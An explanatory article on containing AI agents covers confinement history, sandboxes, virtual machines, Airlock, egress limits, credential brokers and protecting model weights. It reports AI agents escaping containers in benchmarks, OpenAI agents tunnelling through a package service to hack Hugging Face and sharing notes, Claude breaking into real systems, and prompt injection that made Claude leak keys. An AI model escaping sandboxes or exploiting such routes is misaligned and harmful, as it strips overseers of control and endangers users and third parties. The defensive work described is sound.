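# Containing highly capable AI systems, and the risks to users when containment is missing

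## What containment is and whom it protects

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect by technical means that work whether or not the system cooperates. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection cannot email a file to a stranger, however capable the program is and whatever goal it pursues. Containment is also called boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms interchangeably. These limits now matter in everyday use because many AI systems are agents, models that can use tools to run code, browse, send messages or spend money over many steps.

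The people at risk are users and third parties. A user is the person an AI system serves or talks to. A third party is someone who never chose to use the system but is affected by it, such as a stranger who receives an email that an agent wrote.

Alignment, unlike containment, aims to give a system the right goals, so that it behaves well even where it could do harm. Containment is a form of capability control, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished from motivation selection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection restricts its goals.

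Refusal training looks like containment but works more like alignment, because it relies on the model's own output. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, such as writing a computer virus, but if the training fails on an unusual request, nothing else stops the model from complying. By contrast, a bank's $200 limit on a card blocks a $900 charge whatever led the model to attempt it. Written rules have the same weakness as refusal training. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined open-source agents that keep their security guidance in text files for the model to read. Only the model applies that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

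### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

The engineering problem is older than the worry about AI. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different security clearances. Until then, it had kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everyone inside to the highest level. That defence fails once people with lower clearances can log in and write programs, because the attacker may be a legitimate user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on this threat and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read"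 or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the checks can grant itself any permission. It must always run, because any program exempt from it becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

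The study then applied this standard to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson thought such tests could offer little reassurance, because when testers fail to break in, the state of the system's security is still unknown.

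In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), a researcher at Xerox, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Even if the service can access only what the customer gives it, it may do the job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

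Confinement turned out to be hard. A service could hold data in memory until its owner next used it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which Lampson called a legitimate channel, meaning one the service needs for its ordinary business. It could also vary how heavily it loaded the machine, so that another program could read a message in the changes of speed. Lampson called paths like this, which nobody intended for passing information, covert channels. A ban on all contact with other programs would close every path, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His more workable rules require that confinement extend to every untrusted program the confined program calls, and that the customer determine what goes into the bill and the other channels. Where blocking a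 covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much information passes through it.

Lampson writes in his note that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" on it while it runs. This also applies to AI, so the same model can be contained on one computer and uncontained on another.

Anderson's reference monitor protects the users of a shared computer from one another, while Lampson's confinement protects a customer from the supplier of a program the customer uses.

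### Proposals to box an AI

Writers on advanced AI adapted the idea to protect everyone outside the machine from a program that could be dangerous even without a dishonest owner. In 2002, Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, presented the proposal as a dialogue. One speaker suggests sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers, who would release the AI once they were sure it was safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than people would talk them into releasing it, a claim Yudkowsky supported with a role-play called the AI-box experiment.

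Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, linked AI containment back to computer security. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) restated the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to make an AI leakproof as a confinement problem. A later essay, *The AI containment problem*, credits Lampson and applies the two kinds of channel, legitimate and covert, to AI. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, while the processor's cooling fan is a covert one if the AI can control it. Yampolskiy proposed restricting communication itself by grading exchanges according to how much information they pass and working out which questions are safe to ask. The essay claims only that this would give people some extra time to find a permanent solution.

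Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated boxing as one of four capability controls, along with incentives, stunting (limiting the system's abilities) and tripwires, which shut the system down at signs of dangerous behaviour. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that tripwires depend on containment. A system with full control of its hardware could remove them, so they need to be behind a barrier the system cannot cross.

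Babcock and colleagues did the most to turn boxing into an engineering subject. They looked up the major products for sandboxing, which means running a program in a restricted environment where it can see and change only what it has been given, and for virtualization, which makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Every product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. This is probably the strongest evidence in the early literature, and it requires no assumptions about superintelligence, since human researchers had found the flaws. Disconnecting the machine from the internet is not enough either, because the AI could still falsify its own safety tests, disable the monitoring or alter the hardware. Babcock and colleagues recommended several dissimilar barriers, so that a bug in one does not open the whole system. They also worried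 that researchers who find a container too awkward will break some vital part of it to get their work done.

Almost no one in this literature expected containment to work permanently. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought confinement was inherently impractical, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considered capability controls temporary at best. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. Babcock and colleagues accepted that containment is not a long-term solution, but wanted to use it to test systems whose developers were unlikely to get the goals right on the first attempt.

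### Four routes out of a contained system

Most boxing proposals were designed for a system whose only output was text on its operators' screen. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the field, accordingly describes containment as control over what passes between a general AI and humans, a description that is too narrow for an agent.

An AI assistant might read its owner's email, book travel with a stored payment card and run code on the owner's laptop. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, is one similar product. It works across its user's email, calendar, files and web accounts, and needs the passwords and keys to do so. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 more than 360,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and that it already had over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five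 of them critical.

The assistant can affect the world through the host machine, which is the computer it runs on, and through the network. If nothing separates its code from the rest of the laptop, one bad command can erase the owner's photographs or change another program, and these changes remain after the task ends. Booking a flight requires a connection to an airline, but an ordinary laptop connection also reaches the rest of the internet, so the assistant could send the owner's documents elsewhere.

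The sealed-hardware picture left out the route of delegated authority. The owner has given the assistant access to a mailbox and a payment card, so it can use them without breaking into anything, and the mail provider and the bank see a valid login and a valid payment. A perfect barrier around the laptop would not help, because the purchase takes place on other companies' computers with what looks like the owner's consent.

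The remaining route is through what the system tells people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argued that most "oracles", AIs that can only answer questions, would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the answers. They were concerned with powerful future systems, but any system whose output people read can mislead them. If the assistant wrongly reports that the cheap fare has sold out, the owner approves the expensive one, even though every technical limit has worked as designed. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes how people with too little time or confidence to check an AI's advice could begin to act on it automatically, leaving a system that is still contained to make the decisions. Because the text channel is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, closing it would also make the assistant useless.

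One route can open another. A persuasive message to the owner may produce a password, and the password brings new authority.

### How a system comes to be uncontained

An AI system may be uncontained because its limits were broken, as in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out of test environments and hacked other systems, or because people released it on purpose. Sotala gives deliberate release at least as much attention. A company may free its AI to cut costs or because its competitors have done so. Researchers may believe, rightly or wrongly, that their system is safe. Others may think it wrong to confine a mind, or may be desperate enough to take the risk. As evidence that firms will accept large risks for profit, Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch. The industry continued to entrust enormous sums to algorithms afterward.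 The travel assistant's owner clicks "allow all" simply because they are tired of permission requests.

A system is also uncontained when its weights are public. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model with any limits they like, or none. A careful owner can contain a private copy, perhaps more strictly than a commercial service would allow, but nobody can contain all the copies, and that matters most to third parties.

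Engineers can repair a broken limit, and the owner can withdraw the "allow all" permission immediately, but a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Three sources of harm to a user

Harm to the assistant's owner can come from the system itself, an outsider who hijacks it, or a dishonest company that runs it. The system can make a simple mistake or pursue a goal that its developers never meant it to have. An outsider can hijack it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI will read, such as an email, to make it serve someone other than its user. Outsiders can also use malicious add-ons. The security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of these for OpenClaw in February 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. A dishonest operator is a modern form of Lampson's leaking service. Bostrom made a related distinction, which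 an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains. People who pay for an AI have to worry about whether the engineers they hire will serve their interests, and separately about whether the AI will.

Any of the three can use any of the four routes:

| Route | The system itself goes wrong | An outsider hijacks it | The operator is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
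| Host machine | It deletes files while tidying a folder | It installs spying software on the laptop | It collects files that no task required |
| Network | It uploads a private document to a public site | It sends the owner's documents to the outsider | It sends the company a copy of all the owner's mail |
| Delegated authority | It books the same flight five times | It buys goods for the outsider with the card | It favours hotels that pay the company commission |
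| Words to people | It gives a false reason for a dearer fare | It asks the owner's friends for money in the owner's name | It talks the owner into a costlier subscription |

Babcock and colleagues held that an AI with the right values, and a willingness to let people correct it, would not need containment. That is plausible for harm that begins with the system, but it does not cover harm caused by a hijacker. A well-meaning assistant will still pay a forged invoice if it believes the invoice is real.

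Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose actions all need checking. The check doesn't need to establish why the model attempted something, so it can handle mistakes and hijackings in the same way. Existing agents fall short of this proposal. In all four OpenClaw-style agents they tested, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. An intruder who takes over the text-handling code is then well placed to interfere with the file check too, which makes the check hard to call tamper-proof in Anderson's sense.

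The same check may give no protection against a dishonest operator. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers and sets the limits there can also lift them, and the owner will probably never find out. Lampson's answer was to let the customer determine what leaves the program, but few users of a commercial assistant can do that. Third parties have even less control. A friend who receives a plea for money in the owner's name never agreed to the assistant's permissions and cannot change them.

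## Separating the system from the machine it runs on

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls the hardware. To stop an agent from erasing its owner's photographs, a sandbox can filter those requests or give the agent a different kernel to send them to. Either way, the protection holds only if certain hardware and software, called the trusted computing base, work correctly. Weaker kinds of isolation rely on the host's entire kernel and let the agent send requests straight to it, while stronger kinds expose less of the host's software to the agent.

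### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts a single running program, or process. On Linux, an ordinary user can tell the kernel which folders a program may read or change and which system calls it may not make. Apple's macOS has a similar mechanism called Seatbelt. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox of this kind for AI agents. The kernel enforces rules that the user can set in advance, such as "write only in this folder". A small supervising program handles whatever depends on the agent's behaviour at the time, such as which server it is trying to contact. It can also hold back changes to files until the user has looked at them. Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds, and a database ran inside it at full speed. But Sandlock relies on the host kernel and does not defend against the kernel's flaws, so an exploitable kernel bug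 could let the agent escape.

The AI company Anthropic added process restrictions to Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission requests then fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside its own folder without asking, which made the product more convenient. The weak point of this sandbox is a program outside it that decides whether each command runs inside. A hijacked agent or a tired user can get that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

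A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. But the host's kernel still handles every system call, so "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them", as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, warns that one kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape. A careless setting can also allow an escape, since many container options widen access to the host.

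Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks the user fears.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have measured how well AI agents break out of containers. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put each model in a container inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. They stored a secret string of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. A model succeeded only if it submitted that exact string, and a model that escaped the container was still confined to the virtual machine.

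The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known type of weakness that the researchers planted. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that sets up and runs each container, and six the kernel. An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve it. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take under half an hour, and the hardest tasks an estimated one or two hours. The researchers told the models to escape the container but didn't tell them what the weakness was. Each model had five attempts per task.

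The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model in the first round solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2, 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-5.2 figure may understate its ability, since in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. Many attempts cost around a dollar, and success rates rose with the amount of text a model could generate.

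During development, the models also found four escape routes the researchers had not planned, and the team closed each one. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents this as a sign of how easily even security-conscious designers can leave gaps in a container.

The first results went out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in every task, including the hardest. The new models had 40 times the earlier budget per attempt, which explains some of the increase in escapes, but probably not most of it. With the same large budget, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about 30 of roughly 90 attempts. Mythos Preview failed 14, and in all 14 its own attack had made the sandbox stop responding, which an owner might at least notice.

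These numbers measure how well a model exploits an existing security hole, not how often a carefully configured, up-to-date container has one. Nobody was monitoring the agents or trying to stop them during the tests. Still, the easier tasks reproduce mistakes that developers commonly make. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

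### Giving the agent a kernel of its own

A user-space kernel, a middle option between a container and a virtual machine, is an ordinary program that does a kernel's job. The best-known one, gVisor, handles the agent's system calls itself and makes far fewer demands on the host kernel, so most of the host kernel's flaws become harder to reach. But gVisor also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a serious flaw in it, or in the part of the host kernel it still uses, could let the agent escape. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have already found vulnerabilities in gVisor's networking code.

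gVisor's overhead depends on the task. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, in a healthcare company's deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and had an overhead of about 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The agents there waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model, so the extra delay hardly mattered. It matters more for compiling software, which makes many system calls and sometimes depends on details that gVisor does not reproduce.

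A virtual machine gives the agent a complete kernel of its own. The processor and a program called a hypervisor isolate that kernel from the host, so the agent can wreck it without affecting the host's kernel. This isolation depends on the processor, the hypervisor and the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines, and one flaw in any of them may let the agent out. An ordinary virtual machine also imitates a lot of hardware, such as displays and network cards, and the agent can attack the code that does this. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of that code. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code in the cloud, imitates only a few devices. Kata Containers runs containers in small virtual machines, so developers can keep their usual container tools.

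The difference in size seems to matter. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an AI agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine in August 2026 but failed to escape Firecracker.

Stronger isolation doesn't always take longer to start. Wang and Zheng give these approximate times:

| Sandbox | Kind of isolation | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Process restrictions | 6 ms |
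| bubblewrap | Process restrictions | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker | Container | 300 ms |

*Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's startup time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, so its lead over Docker may be smaller than this. Such delays are a nuisance if every short command gets a fresh sandbox, because a coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute, but they are negligible if one sandbox is used for a whole session.

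The practical drawbacks can be larger. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, in a full virtual machine because it could not expect office workers to judge technical commands. The assistant could access only the folder its user had chosen. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, leaving only the code that the agent runs inside it. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security. Corporate customers also complained that their security software could not monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

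Anthropic also uses gVisor for code that its chat service runs on the company's servers. It reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, but that a network filter it had written itself failed.

### Confidential virtual machines

Normally a hypervisor can read all the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so whoever controls it can read the user's data. A confidential virtual machine, a form of trusted execution environment, prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how the chip maker AMD does it. A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor, while other hardware detects tampering with the machine's memory. The hypervisor can still deny the machine resources or switch it off, which is a limitation for a business that needs its software to stay up but reassuring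 for someone who may need to stop an agent.

The user no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or most of its staff, but does have to trust AMD, the software inside the virtual machine, and whoever has physical possession of the computer. One fault in the chip's firmware, its built-in software, can undo the protection. On the first generation of these chips, researchers combined firmware flaws to extract a root secret, which let them forge the hardware's signed statements about what software it had loaded. Others have broken such protections with equipment attached to the memory, and information can also leak through timing.

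All of this protects a program from its host, but containing an agent means protecting the host from the program. A confidential virtual machine confines an agent no more than an ordinary one does, and it makes the agent harder to watch. These protections are useful for containment when they are applied to the supervisor, the software that checks what the agent does.

### How Airlock works

Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, applies this idea. The agent and its supervisor each run in a confidential virtual machine of their own, and the agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. The design uses a security feature of processors based on Arm's technology and works as follows:

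1. The user lists the servers the agent may contact and the folders it may read or change, and supplies the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) it will need. All of this goes to the supervisor's machine.
2. The firmware checks a fingerprint of each machine's starting software against the one its partner expects. If both match, it opens a block of memory that only these two machines can use, and cuts off any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Nobody can reverse this while the machines are running.
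3. When the agent tries to contact a server, the request passes through the shared memory to the supervisor. The supervisor checks it against the user's list, opens the connection itself and relays the data. The agent has only fake credentials, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones for approved requests.
4. The agent's disk is really a folder on the supervisor's machine. Another checker there decides whether the agent may open, create or delete each file.
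5. The supervisor's machine records these actions in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms the entry.

Even if the agent takes over its entire machine, including the kernel, its storage and network requests still go to the supervisor's machine, and it cannot rewrite the rules or the log. The agents that Pirch and colleagues tested had no such barrier around their file checks.

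Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much this slows communication and file operations. A signal from one machine to the other and back took 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed it. Throughput for bulk data was 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long.

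Airlock slowed tasks only modestly for users. The researchers gave the agent OpenClaw 12 everyday tasks, six times each. The average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 with Airlock, or 7%, and to 95.0 with the outside ledger switched on. Most of the task time was spent waiting for the AI model, which Airlock does not affect. The runs varied a good deal, and disk-heavy tasks were 4% faster with Airlock. The figures are provisional. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a small development board that imitates the feature in software.

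Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, hardware or firmware faults, or an agent or host that stops the service. They also don't cover wrong answers or the misuse of services the user has approved. Airlock doesn't close every covert channel, and stored files need separate protection against someone secretly restoring an old copy.

The trusted computing base is also fairly large. It includes everything on the supervisor's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel far bigger than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to verify in 1972. The separation helps because the agent can reach that kernel only through two narrow interfaces. If the agent broke through, it could access the credentials and ignore the rules, but it could not erase entries already in the ledger.

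### Physically disconnected computers

The oldest method is to leave the machine unconnected to anything. This physical boundary holds only if the computer has no working network cable or radio and people are careful about what they carry to and from it. One forgotten wireless card or infected memory stick is enough to break the boundary.

Taking the machine offline is the least convenient option. Most assistants depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, so an offline assistant needs a model whose weights fit on the machine, and it cannot send emails or book flights. Disconnection also protects other computers rather than the one the agent is on. An agent on an offline laptop can still erase the photographs stored there, so the machine should hold nothing the owner would miss. People also still read what the agent writes, which could influence them.

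### How many people use a sandbox

Few people go that far, and many users of coding agents seem to have no separate sandbox. Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one.

Prasakis recruited people for this informal survey from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Such people probably take more precautions than most, and Prasakis thinks the true rate is considerably lower. But the survey may also have missed some sandbox use. Of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox, 7 said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some of them may have been using one without counting it. Adding all seven would bring the total to 33 of 68,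 still just under half.

Lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Of the 35, 21 had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the security wasn't worth the effort. Only 4 had looked into it and found it too hard. Among the 33 people with experience of sandboxes, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to set everything up from scratch, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the rest of the computer. Most of these users never started with a container, whereas Babcock and colleagues had feared that people would break one that got in their way.

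SideKernel, the tool Prasakis built in response, runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine on a Mac. It passed 19 of 23 tests of useful features, the same as Docker's product for agents, while three others passed 12 each. But Prasakis designed and ran the tests, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Some of its convenience comes from relaxing the isolation. When it starts, it automatically shares the user's current folder with the agent, which can then read, change or delete anything in it, including the owner's only copy of the photographs if they are stored there.

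## Limiting network access, credentials and the copying of weights

A sandbox can keep an agent away from its owner's photographs, but the agent has to read some data to be useful, and if the network is open, it can send that data elsewhere. A system's outbound access is the set of network destinations it can reach. For agents, careful engineers block every destination except those on a short approved list, which is called default deny.

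### Denying outbound access by default

Podala Narasimha's design for agents on company servers lets the agent contact only the directory that turns names into network addresses, the service that runs its model, and a gateway, which is a program that handles all its other requests. The list of allowed destinations identifies outside services by name because their numerical addresses change. Code that the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, usually with no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through a program that inspects it, and a person has to approve. The design also restricts what a request may do. For example, an agent may change the number of running copies of a program but may not reduce it to zero. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well any of this works.

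The gateway has to be protected from the agent, for the same reason that Anderson wanted a tamper-proof reference monitor. If the agent can edit the list or open a connection that avoids the gateway, the list no longer limits its network access.

Some commercial products have had no such list. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 to test two of them. One product let customers build their own agents, and the containers that ran the agents' code could contact any address on the internet. The researchers also found security certificates and internal service addresses inside the container, along with files from earlier sessions that could have let one customer read another's data. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add their own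 before putting an agent to real use.

### Approved services as indirect routes

Approving a network destination can give an agent more access than it appears to. Anthropic's desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, could send data only to approved addresses. These had to include Anthropic's own servers, where the model runs, but those servers also accept file uploads from any customer. Outsiders showed Anthropic that a malicious document in the user's folder could make the assistant upload the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because their destination was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants the agent every function available there. It now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

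AI systems can also reach the internet indirectly. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environment did this and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI let them install software through an internal package service that could connect to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in the service to make it relay their requests. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and blocked the flaws it knew about, but within two days the agents got out again through another flaw.

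A contained system's outbound access includes everything its approved services can reach, directly or through other services. Whoever writes the list of approved services has to trace these connections and remove the unnecessary ones. For example, a package service that staff fill in advance doesn't need a live internet connection.

### Telling a model that it has no internet access

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that hosted the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

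The false statement probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies' computers as part of the exercise. One model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, but the model can disobey it. Partners should also verify the sandbox before every evaluation, and should first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

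### One request through a credential broker

Credentials need separate protection, because an agent that can read a password can misuse or leak it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud account keys to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Software that looks for suspicious instructions had little to detect, because the request came from the user.

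A credential broker is a program that holds keys and uses them on an agent's behalf, so the agent never has a key it could leak. In Airlock, the supervisor is the credential broker.

Suppose the travel assistant runs inside Airlock and wants to book a flight. It writes a request to the airline's booking service and attaches its dummy key. The supervisor checks the request's destination and type, such as reading a page or submitting an order, against the owner's rules. If the rules forbid the request, the supervisor blocks it. Otherwise the supervisor swaps in the real key, sends the request itself and passes the airline's reply back to the assistant. The real key never enters the assistant's machine, and the dummy key wouldn't work even if the assistant found another way onto the network.

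Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a website may accidentally repeat the key in its response, which the broker would then pass to the agent. One remedy is a key that works only for the program it was issued to. Another is for the broker to sign each request with a secret that never leaves the broker.

A broker keeps the real key from the assistant, but the assistant can still misuse the account. If the rules let it order from the airline, it can order the same ticket five times, and the broker will add the key each time. The owner also needs a rule, such as a spending limit, that the broker or the bank enforces.

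An agent that works for several people may have broader permissions than the person using it. A junior employee could then use the agent to open files they are not allowed to see. Podala Narasimha's gateway handles this by exchanging the person's token for a narrower one that identifies both the person and the agent. The service that receives the new token allows only actions that both are permitted to take.

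### Short-lived, narrow and shared keys

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task needs. For a credential, this means limiting what it gives access to and how long it works. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own login.

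Old keys often turn up where their owners have forgotten them. OpenAI says that during the July break-in its agents found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset, all of which allowed changes to their owners' material. If the keys had expired after a day, they would probably have stopped working before the agents found them.

A key can also give access to more models than its holder needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible with the key for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. A more restricted key would have given access only to the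 models that the contractors were working on.

Sharing a login among many agents adds further dangers. The log may not show which agent did something, and cancelling the login cuts off all of them. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same login for the package service. The agents used it to leave each other notes on the service, which nobody had intended, and then exploited a flaw that gave the ordinary login administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests in July.

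### Weights and the limit on outbound data

Anthropic could cancel the contractors' access because the models ran on servers under its control. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models after that. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or limits. An outsider, an employee or, in principle, the model itself could steal them.

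Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large. In a report on protecting the ideas behind AI models, RAND, an American research organisation, points out that such ideas can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, while a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers. The developer can also limit how much data leaves those servers per second. Anthropic described such a limit in its 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety standards, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

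A model with a trillion learned numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the network limit is 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, copying the model takes 8 trillion ÷ 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The same limit would delay a 1,000-byte key by less than a thousandth of a second, so it does not protect credentials.

Several things change the time:

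| Situation | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| One terabyte at 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| The same model compressed to half the size | 4.6 days |
| Ten routes out, each with its own 10-megabit limit | 22 hours |
| No special limit, on a 1-gigabit connection | 2.2 hours |
| A patient thief who stays at 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could realistically compress the weights, because models often work nearly as well when their numbers are stored less precisely. The ten routes show why the limit has to apply to all outbound traffic combined. The limit does not stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building.

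The limit only slows the copying, and someone still has to notice it and stop it before most of the file has gone. An alarm that reacts only to high speed would miss a slow theft, so the developer also has to total the data that leaves over weeks and months, and distinguish stolen data from the answers that the model sends to customers. The nine days needed to copy the file at 10 megabits per second may not be enough time to detect the theft. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents had reached the internet. The agents were looking for test answers, but a thief copying weights at that speed would have finished by then. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes once its monitors flag something. In that time, a thief could copy about 2 gigabytes at the same speed, or 0.2% of the file.

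A limit on volume does little against distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that really improve the copying model at dangerous tasks. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes long, all 10,000 could leave in about 13 minutes as ordinary answers to a customer.

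### RAND's security levels and what developers meet

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed five security levels, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations |
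| SL5 | The same states, when the theft is a top priority |

The higher levels require much more than a limit on data. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, mentions 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. SL5 also depends on buildings and hardware that a developer must plan years in advance.

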